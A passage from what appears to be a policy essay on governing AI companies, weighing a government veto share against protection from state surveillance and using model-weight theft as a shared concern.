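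A better argument for leaving some power with the mission's guardians is that people also need protection from governments. Surveillance is the clearest case, because even an elected government is not a neutral judge of whether it should be able to watch its whole population. Courts and legislatures are the usual safeguards, but the law may be years behind the technology. A supplier's refusal can provide some protection in the meantime, as long as the government remains free to use another supplier and to change the law openly.

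Democratic authority also depends on procedure. A vote in Congress to give the government a veto over certain AI decisions would carry much more weight than a share a president obtained privately in return for an export licence or a contract. Most of what Lin struck down in August had come from two social media posts and a four-page memorandum.

How far the government's interest diverges from humanity's depends on the decision, so a designer doesn't have to settle who speaks for humanity in general. Thieves who stole a model's weights would endanger people in every country, so an American official and a conscientious trustee should both want to prevent the theft. They are much more likely to disagree about weapons, surveillance and which countries may buy access. A special share that let the government veto decisions only when they endanger people everywhere would allow it to act where its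 purpose and the mission mostly coincide. It could pursue its other aims through legislation and its choice of suppliers.
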